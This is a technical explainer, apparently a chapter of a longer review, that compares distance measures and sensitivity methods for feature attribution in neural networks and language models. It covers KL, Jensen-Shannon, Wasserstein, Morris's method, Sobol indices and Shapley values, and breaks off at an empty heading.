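The logit difference between cold and flu is 0.43 in the base output, −0.18 after perturbing A (fever) and 0.69 after perturbing B (stiff neck). Fever therefore shifts the output towards flu by 0.61, and a stiff neck shifts it towards cold by 0.26. A stiff neck is a symptom of meningitis, and it favours cold over flu here only because it lowers the probability of flu but not of cold.

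Much of the evidence on these measures comes from activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a language model's internal activity, rather than an input, and measure how the output changes. This gives the effects of internal parts, not feature weights, but it requires the same choice of measure. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the wrong choice can mislead, especially in exploratory work, and favours the logit difference when measures disagree. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers the logit difference to the share of flipped predictions, in a task where the model chooses between two names.

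*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains that logits and probabilities each have advantages. Logits can show that part of a model pushes an answer down even when that answer's probability is already close to zero. When a probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, it changes by only 0.0009, but its natural logarithm changes by 2.30. Probabilities are easier to compare between models because they share a scale from 0 to 1, while the scale of logits often differs. Differences in the models' confidence can still distort the comparison.

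The choice of measure can affect results considerably. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-2 XL, an older language model, on recalling facts about a named subject. With one way of altering the prompts, the relative effect of the last token (a word or part of a word) of the subject's name was 4.33 measured by probability and 1.22 measured by logit difference. With another way, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference.

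Changes in logit difference can also be positive or negative, which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists as a limitation. If the analyst averages them over cases without taking absolute values, they can cancel, as the signed changes in house prices did.

### Comparing whole distributions

Other measures take every answer into account. In the table, each sum runs over all answers $k$, and $m_k$ is the average of $p_k$ and $q_k$.

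| Measure | Formula | Range | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | $\sum_k \lvert p_k-q_k\rvert$ | 0 to 2 | **0.30** | 0.18 |
| Total variation | $\frac12\sum_k \lvert p_k-q_k\rvert$ | 0 to 1 | **0.15** | 0.09 |
| L2 distance | $\sqrt{\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2}$ | 0 to 1.41 | **0.212** | 0.127 |
| KL divergence, base to new | $\sum_k p_k\ln(p_k/q_k)$ | 0 upwards, no limit | 0.046 | **0.079** |
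| KL divergence, new to base | $\sum_k q_k\ln(q_k/p_k)$ | 0 upwards, no limit | 0.046 | **0.152** |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | $\frac12\sum_k p_k\ln(p_k/m_k)+\frac12\sum_k q_k\ln(q_k/m_k)$ | 0 to 0.69 | 0.011 | **0.024** |
| Hellinger distance | $\sqrt{\frac12\sum_k(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k})^2}$ | 0 to 1 | 0.107 | **0.162** |

The first three measures rank A higher and the other four rank B higher.

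Total variation is the amount of probability that moved. It is half the L1 distance, because probability that leaves one answer arrives at another, so L1 counts it twice. The L2 distance squares each change, so it is larger when a few answers account for most of the movement. If 0.10 moves from one answer to another, the L2 distance is 0.141. If the same 0.10 spreads evenly over ten other answers, the L2 distance is 0.105. Total variation is 0.10 in both cases.

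KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is a difference in average surprise. The surprise of an answer is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely answers are more surprising. If answers occur with the base probabilities, the KL divergence from base to new is how much more surprised, on average, someone who expects the new probabilities would be than someone who expects the base probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

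KL depends on the direction in which it is measured. It becomes very large from base to new when a likely answer becomes almost impossible, and from new to base when an almost impossible answer becomes likely. For A, both directions give about 0.046 nats, but for B they give 0.079 and 0.152. Anyone publishing a KL-based weight should therefore state the direction.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so swapping them doesn't change the result. It can't exceed about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, because an answer's average probability is always at least half of its probability in either distribution. Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities and is also symmetric.

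A distance in the strict sense is zero only for identical outputs, is the same in both directions, and never makes a direct route longer than a detour through a third output. Total variation and Hellinger distance meet these conditions, as the textbook *Data Assimilation* (2015) notes, but KL doesn't. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) shows that these two distances also bound each other. With the formulas above, the relation is

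$$H^2\le \text{TV}\le\sqrt2\,H$$

A small value of one measure therefore guarantees a fairly small value of the other. The two measures can still disagree. Feature A's total variation of 0.15 is almost at its upper limit of 0.151, while feature B's 0.09 is well below its limit of 0.229. Gibbs and Su collect many such relations in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, a review of ten measures.

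In *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning*, Openja, Laberge and Khomh (2023) swap the values of one feature, such as gender, and compare the model's predictions before and after using Hellinger, total variation, Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein distances. They compare the distribution of predictions across a dataset, which can miss changes in individual outputs. If a swap turns one approval into a refusal and one refusal into an approval, the overall shares stay the same even though two decisions changed.

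### Why rare answers change the ranking

Total variation depends only on how much probability moves, while KL, Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger also depend on how likely each answer was before the change. For example, if the 0.09 taken from flu goes to cold instead of meningitis, the output is (0.69, 0.30, 0.01). Total variation is still 0.09, but KL from base to new drops from 0.079 to 0.018 nats, and Hellinger distance from 0.162 to 0.067.

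The terms of the KL formula show why. In the original example, the fall in flu adds 0.102, and the rise in meningitis subtracts only 0.023, because the formula multiplies each logarithm by the answer's base probability, which is 0.01 for meningitis. For feature A, the fall in cold adds 0.173, but the rise in flu subtracts 0.127, which cancels most of it. The rise therefore cancels much less of the fall when probability moves to a rare answer than when it moves to a common one.

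Hellinger distance gives a similar result because taking square roots makes a change in a small probability count more than an equal change in a large one. Both probabilities change by 0.09, but the square root of meningitis's probability rises by 0.216, from 0.1 to 0.316, while the square root of flu's falls by only 0.077.

A measure that responds to unlikely answers is useful in diagnosis, where a 10% chance of meningitis calls for urgent tests. It is less useful when the unlikely answers don't matter. For example, a language model gives some probability to thousands of unlikely words at each step, and a measure that includes them all can give a feature a large weight because of changes that no reader would notice.

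### When some answers are closer than others

None of the measures so far depend on what the answers mean. Swapping the labels "cold" and "meningitis" in every output would leave all seven values unchanged. Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, adds this information. The analyst sets a distance between each pair of answers, and the measure is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is probability multiplied by distance:

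$$W(p,q)=\min_{\gamma}\sum_{a,b}\gamma_{ab}\,d(a,b)$$

Here $\gamma_{ab}$ is the amount of probability moved from answer $a$ to answer $b$, and the moves must turn $p$ into $q$. If the answers lie on a line, the result equals the area between the two cumulative distributions.

Suppose a doctor places the diagnoses on a scale of severity, with cold at 0, flu at 1 and meningitis at 10. Perturbing A moves 0.15 of the probability between cold and flu, a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.15. Perturbing B moves 0.09 between flu and meningitis, a distance of 9, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.81 and B ranks first. If every pair of diagnoses is one unit apart, Wasserstein distance equals total variation and A ranks first. In general, Wasserstein distance lies between total variation times the smallest distance between two answers and total variation times the largest. *Statistical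 Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) reviews this and other relations. The analyst needs to justify the chosen distances because they can decide the ranking.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses similarities instead of distances. With a similarity $k(a,b)$ for each pair of answers, its formula is

$$\text{MMD}(p,q)=\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}k(a,b)\,(p_a-q_a)(p_b-q_b)}$$

If the similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones, MMD equals the L2 distance. Energy distance, a closely related measure, is useful when the analyst has samples of answers but no probabilities.

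### Small changes and the square

KL also widens the gaps between feature weights, because for small changes it grows roughly with the square of the probability moved. Suppose perturbing one feature moves 0.02 of probability from cold to flu, and perturbing another moves 0.04. By total variation, the second effect is twice the first. KL from base to new gives 0.00084 and 0.00332 nats, a ratio of almost four to one. If the analyst scales the weights to sum to one, the features get 33% and 67% by total variation but 20% and 80% by KL.

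This follows from an approximation that holds for any small change. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives it for changes to a language model's internal state, and the same algebra applies to inputs. If the perturbation changes the logit of answer $k$ by $\Delta z_k$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)\approx\frac12\sum_k p_k\,(\Delta z_k-\overline{\Delta z})^2$$

where $\overline{\Delta z}$ is the average logit change, weighted by the base probabilities. In words, KL is about half the variance of the logit changes. A change that is the same for every logit has no variance and gives zero, as it should. When every logit change doubles, the variance quadruples.

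Taking the square root of KL brings the ratio back to about two to one. This changes the features' shares but not their ranking for a single case. For small changes, Jensen-Shannon divergence also grows with the square of the change and is about a quarter of KL (0.011 against 0.046 for feature A). The formula for Hellinger distance already includes a square root, so it grows in proportion to a small change.

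The approximation can fail when a rare answer becomes much more likely. For feature A it gives 0.044 nats, close to the exact 0.046. For feature B it gives 0.037, less than half of the exact 0.079, so it would reverse the ranking of the two features. The probability of meningitis rose tenfold, which isn't a small change on the logit scale.

The square also creates a problem for shortcuts that rely on derivatives. One such shortcut, attribution patching, estimates the effect of a replacement by multiplying the derivative at the original value by the size of the change, which avoids a separate run for each replacement. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) shows that the error of this first-order estimate consists mainly of a quadratic term, plus a smaller cubic remainder. For KL measured from the base output, the first-order estimate is zero for every feature, even those that matter. This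 is because KL is at its minimum when nothing changes, so its slope there is zero. Adding the quadratic term fixes this, as does running the network on the altered input. The logit difference generally has a nonzero slope at the starting point, so a first-order estimate can work for it.

### Change in output and change in error

Unlike the measures above, change in error, which CXPlain and the permutation test use, requires the correct answer. A common measure of error is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The table shows the log loss in the example for each possible correct diagnosis.

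| Correct diagnosis | Base | Feature A perturbed | Feature B perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Flu | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.20 |
| Meningitis | 4.61 | 4.61 | 2.30 |

If the patient has flu, perturbing A lowers the error by 0.33 and perturbing B raises it by 0.26. If the patient has a cold, perturbing A raises the error and perturbing B leaves it unchanged. The outputs, and therefore the change in output, are the same in every row, but the change in error depends on which illness the patient has.

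KL links the change in output to the change in error. Weighting the changes in error by the base probabilities gives 0.60 × 0.288 − 0.39 × 0.325 = 0.046 for feature A, which is its KL from base to new. The same sum for feature B gives 0.079. KL from base to new is therefore the expected rise in log loss if the network's original probabilities are right. If they are wrong, the actual rise can be larger, smaller or even negative.

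*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) measures correctness and influence separately in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. To measure correctness, it compares the system's answer with a reference answer. To measure a document's influence, it removes the document and checks whether the answer or its citations change. A document can strongly influence a wrong answer, so a high sensitivity weight is not evidence that a feature helps the network.

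### Tests of Jensen-Shannon against its rivals

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, compared distance measures on a task where annotators had marked the right result. A language model answers a question using a supplied text, and the method has to find the sentence that the answer came from. This task is known as context attribution. The method works as follows:

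1. The model answers the question with the full text available.
2. The researchers delete one sentence and keep the original answer fixed.
3. At each token of the answer, they compare the model's probabilities for that position with and without the sentence.
4. They add up the Jensen-Shannon divergences over the whole answer.
5. They repeat this for every sentence and pick the one with the largest total.

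They ran this on up to 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, using four models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, and scored each method by how often its top sentence was the one annotators had marked. They also tried KL, total variation, Wasserstein distance and MMD in place of Jensen-Shannon, and report that Jensen-Shannon gave the best trade-off between accuracy and the amount of computation on all three datasets. They present this comparison in graphs without stating the accuracies, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The gain of about 10.7% they highlight is over other attribution methods, not over other distance measures.

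Wasserstein distance and MMD require a distance or similarity between every pair of tokens, and one of the models has a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. The extra computation would make these measures a poor choice even if they were just as accurate as the others. KL and Jensen-Shannon require the same amount of computation, so any advantage Jensen-Shannon has over KL must come from accuracy.

Li and colleagues also argue that Jensen-Shannon should do better, but their arguments are weaker than the measurements. They object that KL becomes very large when deleting a sentence brings a token's probability close to zero, and that its direction is arbitrary. The first objection is sound, since a few such tokens can dominate a sum over a long answer. The second applies less when an analyst has a reason to choose a direction, such as the link with log loss.

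One argument against Wasserstein distance is that tokens have no natural distance from each other. Counting changed letters, for instance, would put "Paris" closer to "Party" than to "Lyon", although Paris and Lyon are closer in meaning. This is a good argument when the outputs are tokens, but it doesn't apply to answers with an obvious order, such as credit grades or levels of pain.

One argument for using Jensen-Shannon instead of total variation is that total variation gives the same score to a harmless change and to one that flips the answer. Suppose three tokens have probabilities (0.52, 0.43, 0.05). Moving 0.05 from the third token to the second gives (0.52, 0.48, 0.00), which leaves the first token on top. Moving 0.05 from the first token to the second gives (0.47, 0.48, 0.05), which puts the second on top. Total variation is 0.05 both times. But Jensen-Shannon does worse on this example,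 because it gives the harmless change a score of 0.018 nats and the flip only 0.0013, about 14 times less.

In one published example, a sentence scores 41.86 for the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre." Each token can add at most 1 bit, and the answer is only 22 characters long, so the formula as stated can't produce this score. An unstated scaling factor might explain it, and multiplying every score by the same factor wouldn't change which sentence ranks first.

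The choice of measure doesn't always matter. *Weight Patching* (2026) mapped the most important parts of Llama-3.1-8B twice, once with KL and once with a measure of similarity between internal states. On the task it tested, the two maps looked nearly identical. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found less agreement between measures when comparing two versions of GPT-2 Small, one of them trained to withstand small disturbances. Measured by logit difference, that version used fewer internal features to choose between two names in all three repeats. When the effect of removing each feature was measured by KL over all possible next tokens, it still used fewer overall, but the result reversed in one repeat. This KL also includes changes unrelated to the two names.

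### What a changed answer implies

Many systems return only text, so an analyst can see whether the answer changed but can't calculate KL. Faizan and Alharthi were in this position, and they relied on how many words two answers share. They also proved that a changed answer implies a minimum KL. Suppose the network gives its top answer a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ below one half, and always returns the likeliest answer. If a perturbation changes the answer, then

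$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)\ge 2\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)^2$$

The proof first bounds total variation. After the perturbation, some other answer is at least as likely as the old one, so the old answer's probability is at most one half. It was at least $1-\varepsilon$ before, so it fell by at least $\frac12-\varepsilon$, and total variation is at least that large. Pinsker's inequality then gives the bound on KL, which in nats is at least twice the square of total variation.

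If a network gives its top answer a probability of 0.90, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and a changed answer implies a KL of at least 0.32 nats. The guarantee is weak when the top answer's original probability is low. In the diagnosis example, that probability is 0.60, so the minimum is only 0.02 nats, and feature A's actual KL is 0.046. For longer texts, the guarantee applies to the first token at which the two answers differ.

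A large shift in the probabilities can leave the same answer on top, so an unchanged answer is poor evidence that a feature had no effect. If the probabilities of two answers go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the first answer still wins, but KL is 0.226 nats. (Faizan and Alharthi use this example but give the value as 0.092, which doesn't match their formula.) Perturbing feature B also leaves the answer unchanged, even though it produces a larger KL than perturbing feature A.

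The result is a theorem, and Faizan and Alharthi didn't measure KL in their system. The theorem assumes that the system always picks the most likely token. When a system samples its answers at random, two runs can differ even if the probabilities are identical.

### Logits, logarithms and probabilities of one token

Even for a single answer, the ranking of features might depend on whether the analyst uses its logit, log-probability or probability. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested this on 120 general knowledge questions with OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model that sends each token through a few of its many specialised blocks, called experts. Nguyen scored every prompt token three times, changing only which of these quantities was used, and compared the rankings.

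| Quantities compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The lowest agreement is between log-probability and probability, which is surprising because one is just the logarithm of the other. Their derivatives with respect to any feature $x_j$ are related by

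$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j}=p\,\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial x_j}$$

Switching from log-probability to probability multiplies every feature's derivative at a given input by the same number, $p$, so the ranking can't change and the correlation should be exactly 1. Nguyen attributes the differences to this rescaling, but rescaling at a single input isn't enough to cause them.

The gap can arise because Nguyen used integrated gradients. The probability $p$ varies along the path from the blank input to the real one, so the parts where the token is already likely count for more when the analyst explains probability rather than log-probability. Suppose only feature 1 affects the output in the first half of the path, raising the token's probability from 0.01 to 0.10, and only feature 2 affects it in the second half, raising the probability from 0.10 to 0.80. Feature 1 contributes 2.30 to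 the log-probability and feature 2 contributes 2.08, so feature 1 ranks first. Their contributions to the probability are 0.09 and 0.70, so feature 2 ranks first on that measure.

Numerical error may also lower the correlations. The contributions from integrated gradients should add up to the total change in output between the blank and the real input. On this model, the median error in that sum was 56% with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, because the model's choice of experts jumps as the input changes. Nguyen doesn't report how well two rankings of the same quantity agree when the number of steps differs, so there is no baseline for judging a correlation of 0.47. Rankings from integrated gradients on this model are unstable when the quantity changes, but the results don't establish how much of the instability comes from the quantity itself.

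The correlations don't directly apply to weights from single perturbations, which involve no path. If every perturbation lowers the token's probability, probability and log-probability always rank the features in the same order, because a bigger fall in one is a bigger fall in the other. The order can differ when some perturbations raise the probability and others lower it. For example, a fall from 0.50 to 0.30 is a change of 0.20 in probability and 0.51 in log-probability. A rise from 0.50 to 0.75 is a larger change in probability, 0.25, but a smaller one in log-probability, 0.41.

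Changes in a token's logit can rank features differently from changes in its probability, even when all the changes have the same sign, because the probability also depends on the other tokens' logits. A perturbation that lowers every logit equally changes the token's logit but not its probability.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the analyst wants to know.

| Question | Suitable measure |
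|---|---|
| Would the decision have been different? | Change of answer |
| How much does the feature affect the chance of one particular answer? | Change in its probability, or in its log-probability if the answer is rare |
| Does the feature favour one answer over a specific rival? | Logit difference |
| How much probability moves overall? | Total variation |
| Does the output change in any way, including in rare answers? | Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger distance |
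| How much would log loss rise if the original probabilities were right? | KL from base to new |
| Are some changes of answer worse than others? | Wasserstein distance, with the chosen distances stated |
| Does the feature make the network more accurate? | Change in error, which requires correct answers |

If the analyst will scale the weights into percentages, total variation and Hellinger distance are safer than KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence. For small changes in output, the two divergences grow roughly with the square of the change, which exaggerates the gap between strong and weak features. Taking their square root corrects this.

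Calculating several measures takes almost no extra computation, since they all use the same two runs of the network. The choice of measure hardly matters if they all rank the features the same way, and if they don't, you can usually see why from the probabilities. In the diagnosis example, a clinic that wants to know which symptom decides between cold and flu should rank fever first, while one that screens for meningitis should rank a stiff neck first.

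## Combining cases, and features that act together

A distance measure scores how much the output changes when one feature of one case is perturbed. This score is the feature's local weight, and it applies only to that case. A global weight combines a feature's local weights from many cases, usually by averaging them. A bank needs local weights to explain a refusal to an applicant. If a regulator asks whether the bank's model relies on postcodes in general, the bank needs the global weight for postcode.

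### What an average hides

Suppose a network outputs the product $x_1x_2$, where each feature is −1 or 1 and both values are equally common. The table shows how the output changes when $x_1$ rises from −1 to 1, with the sum $x_1+x_2$ for comparison.

| Value of $x_2$ | Change in $x_1x_2$ | Change in $x_1+x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | +2 |
| 1 | +2 | +2 |
| Signed average | 0 | 2 |
| Absolute average | 2 | 2 |

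The signed average for the product is zero, although every change of $x_1$ changes the output. The absolute average is 2 for both functions, so it doesn't distinguish them. Reporting both averages shows that $x_1$ affects the product and, from the gap between them, that the direction of the effect varies.

Both averages also hide large but rare effects. Suppose a network recommends medicines, and removing a recorded penicillin allergy changes the output by 0.5 for one patient in a hundred and has no effect for the rest. The allergy's global weight is 0.005, the same as that of a feature that changes every output by 0.005. The allergy could therefore rank near the bottom by global weight, even though it may be the most important feature for the patients who have it. The largest local weight, or the share of cases with a local weight above some threshold, would reveal this effect.

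The Korean group behind the basic formula later moved to local weights. In *MBNR*, Park, Im and colleagues (2004) trained a network to give each case its own feature weights, used those weights to find similar past cases, and demonstrated the system on four datasets. This makes sense if, for example, a garden affects the price of a suburban house but not of a city flat. A single global weight for gardens would be too low for the houses and too high for the flats, whereas local weights can favour sales with similar gardens only where gardens matter. The gain may be small in practice, since LIME, which also works case by case, did not clearly beat global weights.

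### Morris's method

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris published a method for finding out which inputs matter in a slow computer model. It changes one feature at a time, but from many starting points, and it summarises the effects with more than one number:

1. Scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, and divide the range into a few levels, such as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
2. Pick a starting point by choosing a random level for each feature.
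3. Move one feature by a fixed step $\Delta$, and divide the change in output by $\Delta$. The result is an elementary effect of that feature.
4. Leave the feature at its new value and move the next one, until every feature has moved once.
5. Repeat from other random starting points, typically between 4 and 15 in total.
6. For each feature, calculate the mean of its elementary effects, the mean of their absolute values, and their standard deviation.

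In symbols, the elementary effect of feature $j$ at the point $x$ is

$$EE_j(x)=\frac{f(x+\Delta e_j)-f(x)}{\Delta}$$

Morris used only the mean and the standard deviation of each feature's effects. In 2007, Francesca Campolongo and colleagues added the mean absolute value so that positive and negative effects would not cancel. With $r$ starting points and $d$ features, the method needs $r(d+1)$ runs, so ten features and ten starting points need 110 runs.

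A large standard deviation means that the feature's effect depends on the starting point. The response to the feature may be curved, or the feature may interact with another one. Suppose a rise of 5 degrees adds 20 predicted ice cream sales from half of the starting points and 40 from the other half. The mean change and the mean absolute change are both 30, and the standard deviation is 10. A network could produce these numbers through a curve, if sales climb faster on days that are already warm, or through an interaction, if the same rise adds 20 sales on weekdays and 40 at weekends.

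A few more runs can separate the two explanations. The analyst can keep the day fixed and raise the temperature in equal steps. If the effects of those steps differ, the output is a curved function of temperature. The analyst can also apply the same step from the same starting temperature on a weekday and at a weekend. Any difference between those two effects shows that temperature and day interact.

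A global sensitivity weight is close to Morris's mean absolute value, with each case as a starting point. Recording the signs and spread of the changes requires no extra runs. In the three-house example, the garden's changes have a standard deviation of 7.1, nearly as large as its weight of 8.3. Part of this spread might only reflect differences in garden size, since setting a large garden to zero is a bigger step than setting a small one to zero. Dividing each change by the size of its step, as Morris does, corrects for this. Starting from real cases also avoids some of the impossible combinations that random starting points can create.

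### When either feature is enough, and when both are necessary

Changing one feature at a time can be very misleading when every change starts from the same input. Suppose a language model answers a question about a text, and the output is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. In one version of the text, sentences A and B both state the fact the model needs, so either is enough. In another version, they state different facts and the model needs both.

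| Sentences present | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

If either of two sentences, A and B, is enough for the model to answer, deleting one changes nothing because the other is still there. Both score 0, although deleting both would lose the answer. If both are necessary, deleting either one takes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, twice the output. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, use this example to prove that the weights from single removals need not add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none.

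Neural networks can also behave as if either feature were enough because of saturation, where part of the network has reached its limit. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a tiny network. It has two inputs, $i_1$ and $i_2$, one hidden node and one output:

$$h=\max(0,\;1-i_1-i_2),\qquad y=1-h$$

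With both inputs at 1, $h$ is 0 and $y$ is 1. Setting only $i_1$ or only $i_2$ to 0 leaves $h$ at 0, so $y$ doesn't change. Setting both to 0 raises $h$ to 1 and lowers $y$ to 0. The derivatives don't show the inputs' effect here either, since they are zero whenever the inputs add up to more than 1.

Their method, DeepLIFT, compares the actual input with a reference input, here two zeros, and works backwards through the network. At each node it divides the change in activation among the inputs that caused it. From the reference to the actual input, the expression $1-i_1-i_2$ falls by 2, from 1 to −1, but $h$ falls by only 1. Each unit of the expression's fall therefore counts for half, and each input gets a credit of 0.5. The credits add up to the change in $y$, and calculating them takes only a single backward pass.

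DeepLIFT's simpler rule wrongly gives all the credit to the smaller input in the function $\min(i_1,i_2)$, which is high only if both inputs are high. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. With inputs of 5 and 3, removing one input at a time gives each a weight of 3. Both inputs get credit, but the weights add up to 6, twice the output.

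Averaging over many cases reduces the redundancy problem if some cases contain one feature without the other. If a quarter of the texts contain A alone, deleting A changes the answer in that quarter, and A's global weight is 0.25. But exact copies never occur apart, so their weights stay at zero however many cases the analyst adds. Copies are also one reason two networks trained on the same data can weight the same feature differently.

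### The geometric objection

In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni use geometry to argue against changing one feature at a time. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1 and the analyst starts at the centre, where each feature is 0.5. The possible inputs fill a cube if there are three features, and a higher-dimensional cube if there are more. A single change can move the input at most 0.5 from the centre, so every input tested lies inside a ball with a radius of 0.5. The ball's share of the cube's volume is

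$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\,\Gamma(d/2+1)}$$

where $\Gamma(d/2+1)$ is the factorial of $d/2$, extended to fractions. The share drops quickly as the number of features grows.

| Number of features | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

With many features, almost all of the volume of the input space is in the corners, where several features are far from their central values at once. In UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that explodes only for a particular combination of inputs, which changing one input at a time would never reveal. He says 96 in 100 sensitivity analyses in 2014 had this flaw, but adds that the method works well if the model is linear.

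The percentages are correct, but volume is a questionable measure of what an analyst has learned. Single changes all lie on a few lines through the centre, which have zero volume, but so does a set of a thousand random points in the cube. Missing the corners matters only if the network behaves differently there. If the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, single changes across each feature's full range are enough to predict every corner. Many corners also contain inputs that never occur, such as the adult-sized toddler. The objection is strongest when someone presents weights from one starting point as a description of the whole network.

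It has little force against a local question. An applicant who asks whether a slightly higher income would have changed the bank's decision doesn't need to know how the network treats people with completely different finances. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, point out that a network's behaviour near a case depends only on its outputs near that case, so running it there often enough gives the answer. They also calculate how often. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in input. If the analyst tries $n$ random values of a feature within a range $\delta$ of its actual value, the probability of detecting an effect of size $\varepsilon$ is

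$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, five random values give a probability of 92%. If ten features can vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A local question about one feature therefore takes only a few runs with different replacement values, but a question about joint changes takes many runs even when it is local.

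### Removing features together

The most direct way to find an interaction is to remove two features at once. For features A and B, the interaction is

$$I_{AB}=f(A,B)-f(A)-f(B)+f(\varnothing)$$

where the brackets list which of the two features are still present, and all other features stay as they were. If either feature is enough, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If both are necessary, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A negative interaction here means redundancy, a positive one means that the features need each other, and zero means that their effects simply add up.

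Ten features have 45 pairs, but a thousand features have 499,500. Even testing every pair can miss redundancy, because if three sentences in a text state the same fact, removing any two still leaves it stated once. Detecting this would require testing groups of three, and a thousand features have about 166 million of them.

If an analyst suspects that a group of features interact, one extra run can help check. The analyst removes the whole group and compares the change in output with the sum of the separate changes, keeping the signs. In the example, removing both sentences changes the output by 1, while the separate changes add up to 0 if either sentence is enough and to 2 if both are necessary. In a larger group, these two kinds of interaction can offset each other, so a match doesn't prove that the features don't interact.

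### Sobol indices

The mathematician Ilya Sobol' proposed splitting the variance of a model's output into parts that belong to single features and parts that belong to combinations. Each feature gets two indices:

$$S_j=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[f\mid x_j]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)},\qquad S_{Tj}=\frac{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(f\mid x_{-j})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

The first-order index $S_j$ is the share of the variance that comes from feature $j$ alone. The total index $S_{Tj}$ also includes every interaction that involves the feature.

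For the product $x_1x_2$, the average output is zero whether $x_1$ is −1 or 1, so the first-order index of $x_1$ is 0. Once $x_2$ is fixed, all the remaining variance comes from $x_1$, so its total index is 1. For the sum $x_1+x_2$, both indices of $x_1$ are 0.5. If the output is a curved function of a single feature, both indices of that feature are 1. The difference between the two indices therefore measures interactions but not curvature, whereas Morris's standard deviation combines the two.

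The total index has a close connection to sensitivity weights. If the features are independent, it equals half the average squared change in output when a new random value replaces feature $j$, divided by the variance of the output:

$$S_{Tj}=\frac{E\big[(f(x)-f(x_{-j},x_j'))^2\big]}{2\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

Changing one feature at a time, as shuffling does, can detect interactions of every order, as long as the changes start from many points that cover the data. It doesn't show which other features are involved.

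The usual procedure needs $N(d+2)$ runs for $d$ features, where $N$ is often hundreds or thousands. Ten features with $N=1{,}000$ need 12,000 runs. When features are correlated, the variance no longer splits cleanly into separate parts, and drawing the features independently again produces unrealistic inputs.

### Shapley values

The formula for the Shapley value turns the average over every order of adding features into a sum over subsets. If $v(S)$ is the output with only the features in $S$ present, then

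$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq X\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $X$ is the set of all features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ arrive before feature $j$.

Two sentences can arrive in only two orders. If either sentence is enough, the first to arrive adds 1 and the second adds 0. If both are necessary, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each sentence arrives first in one of the two orders, so its average is one half in both cases.

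| Measure | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Removing A, removing B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| First-order Sobol index of each | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total Sobol index of each | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The Sobol indices in the table assume that all four combinations of A and B are equally common. They are the same in both columns because variance depends on the square of each effect, and squaring removes the sign of the interaction.

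Shapley values avoid both the misleading zeros and the sum of 2. They always add up to the difference between the full output and the output with no features, features with identical contributions get equal values, and a feature that never adds anything gets zero. But someone who wants to shorten the text can't tell from Shapley values whether a sentence can go. One of the two sentences can go if either is enough, and neither can if both are necessary, but the Shapley values are the same in both situations. Single removal gives the right answer for each sentence taken separately.

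An exact calculation covers 1,024 subsets for ten features and about a million for twenty. Sampling some of the subsets takes less computation but adds random error to the values.

### The impossibility theorem

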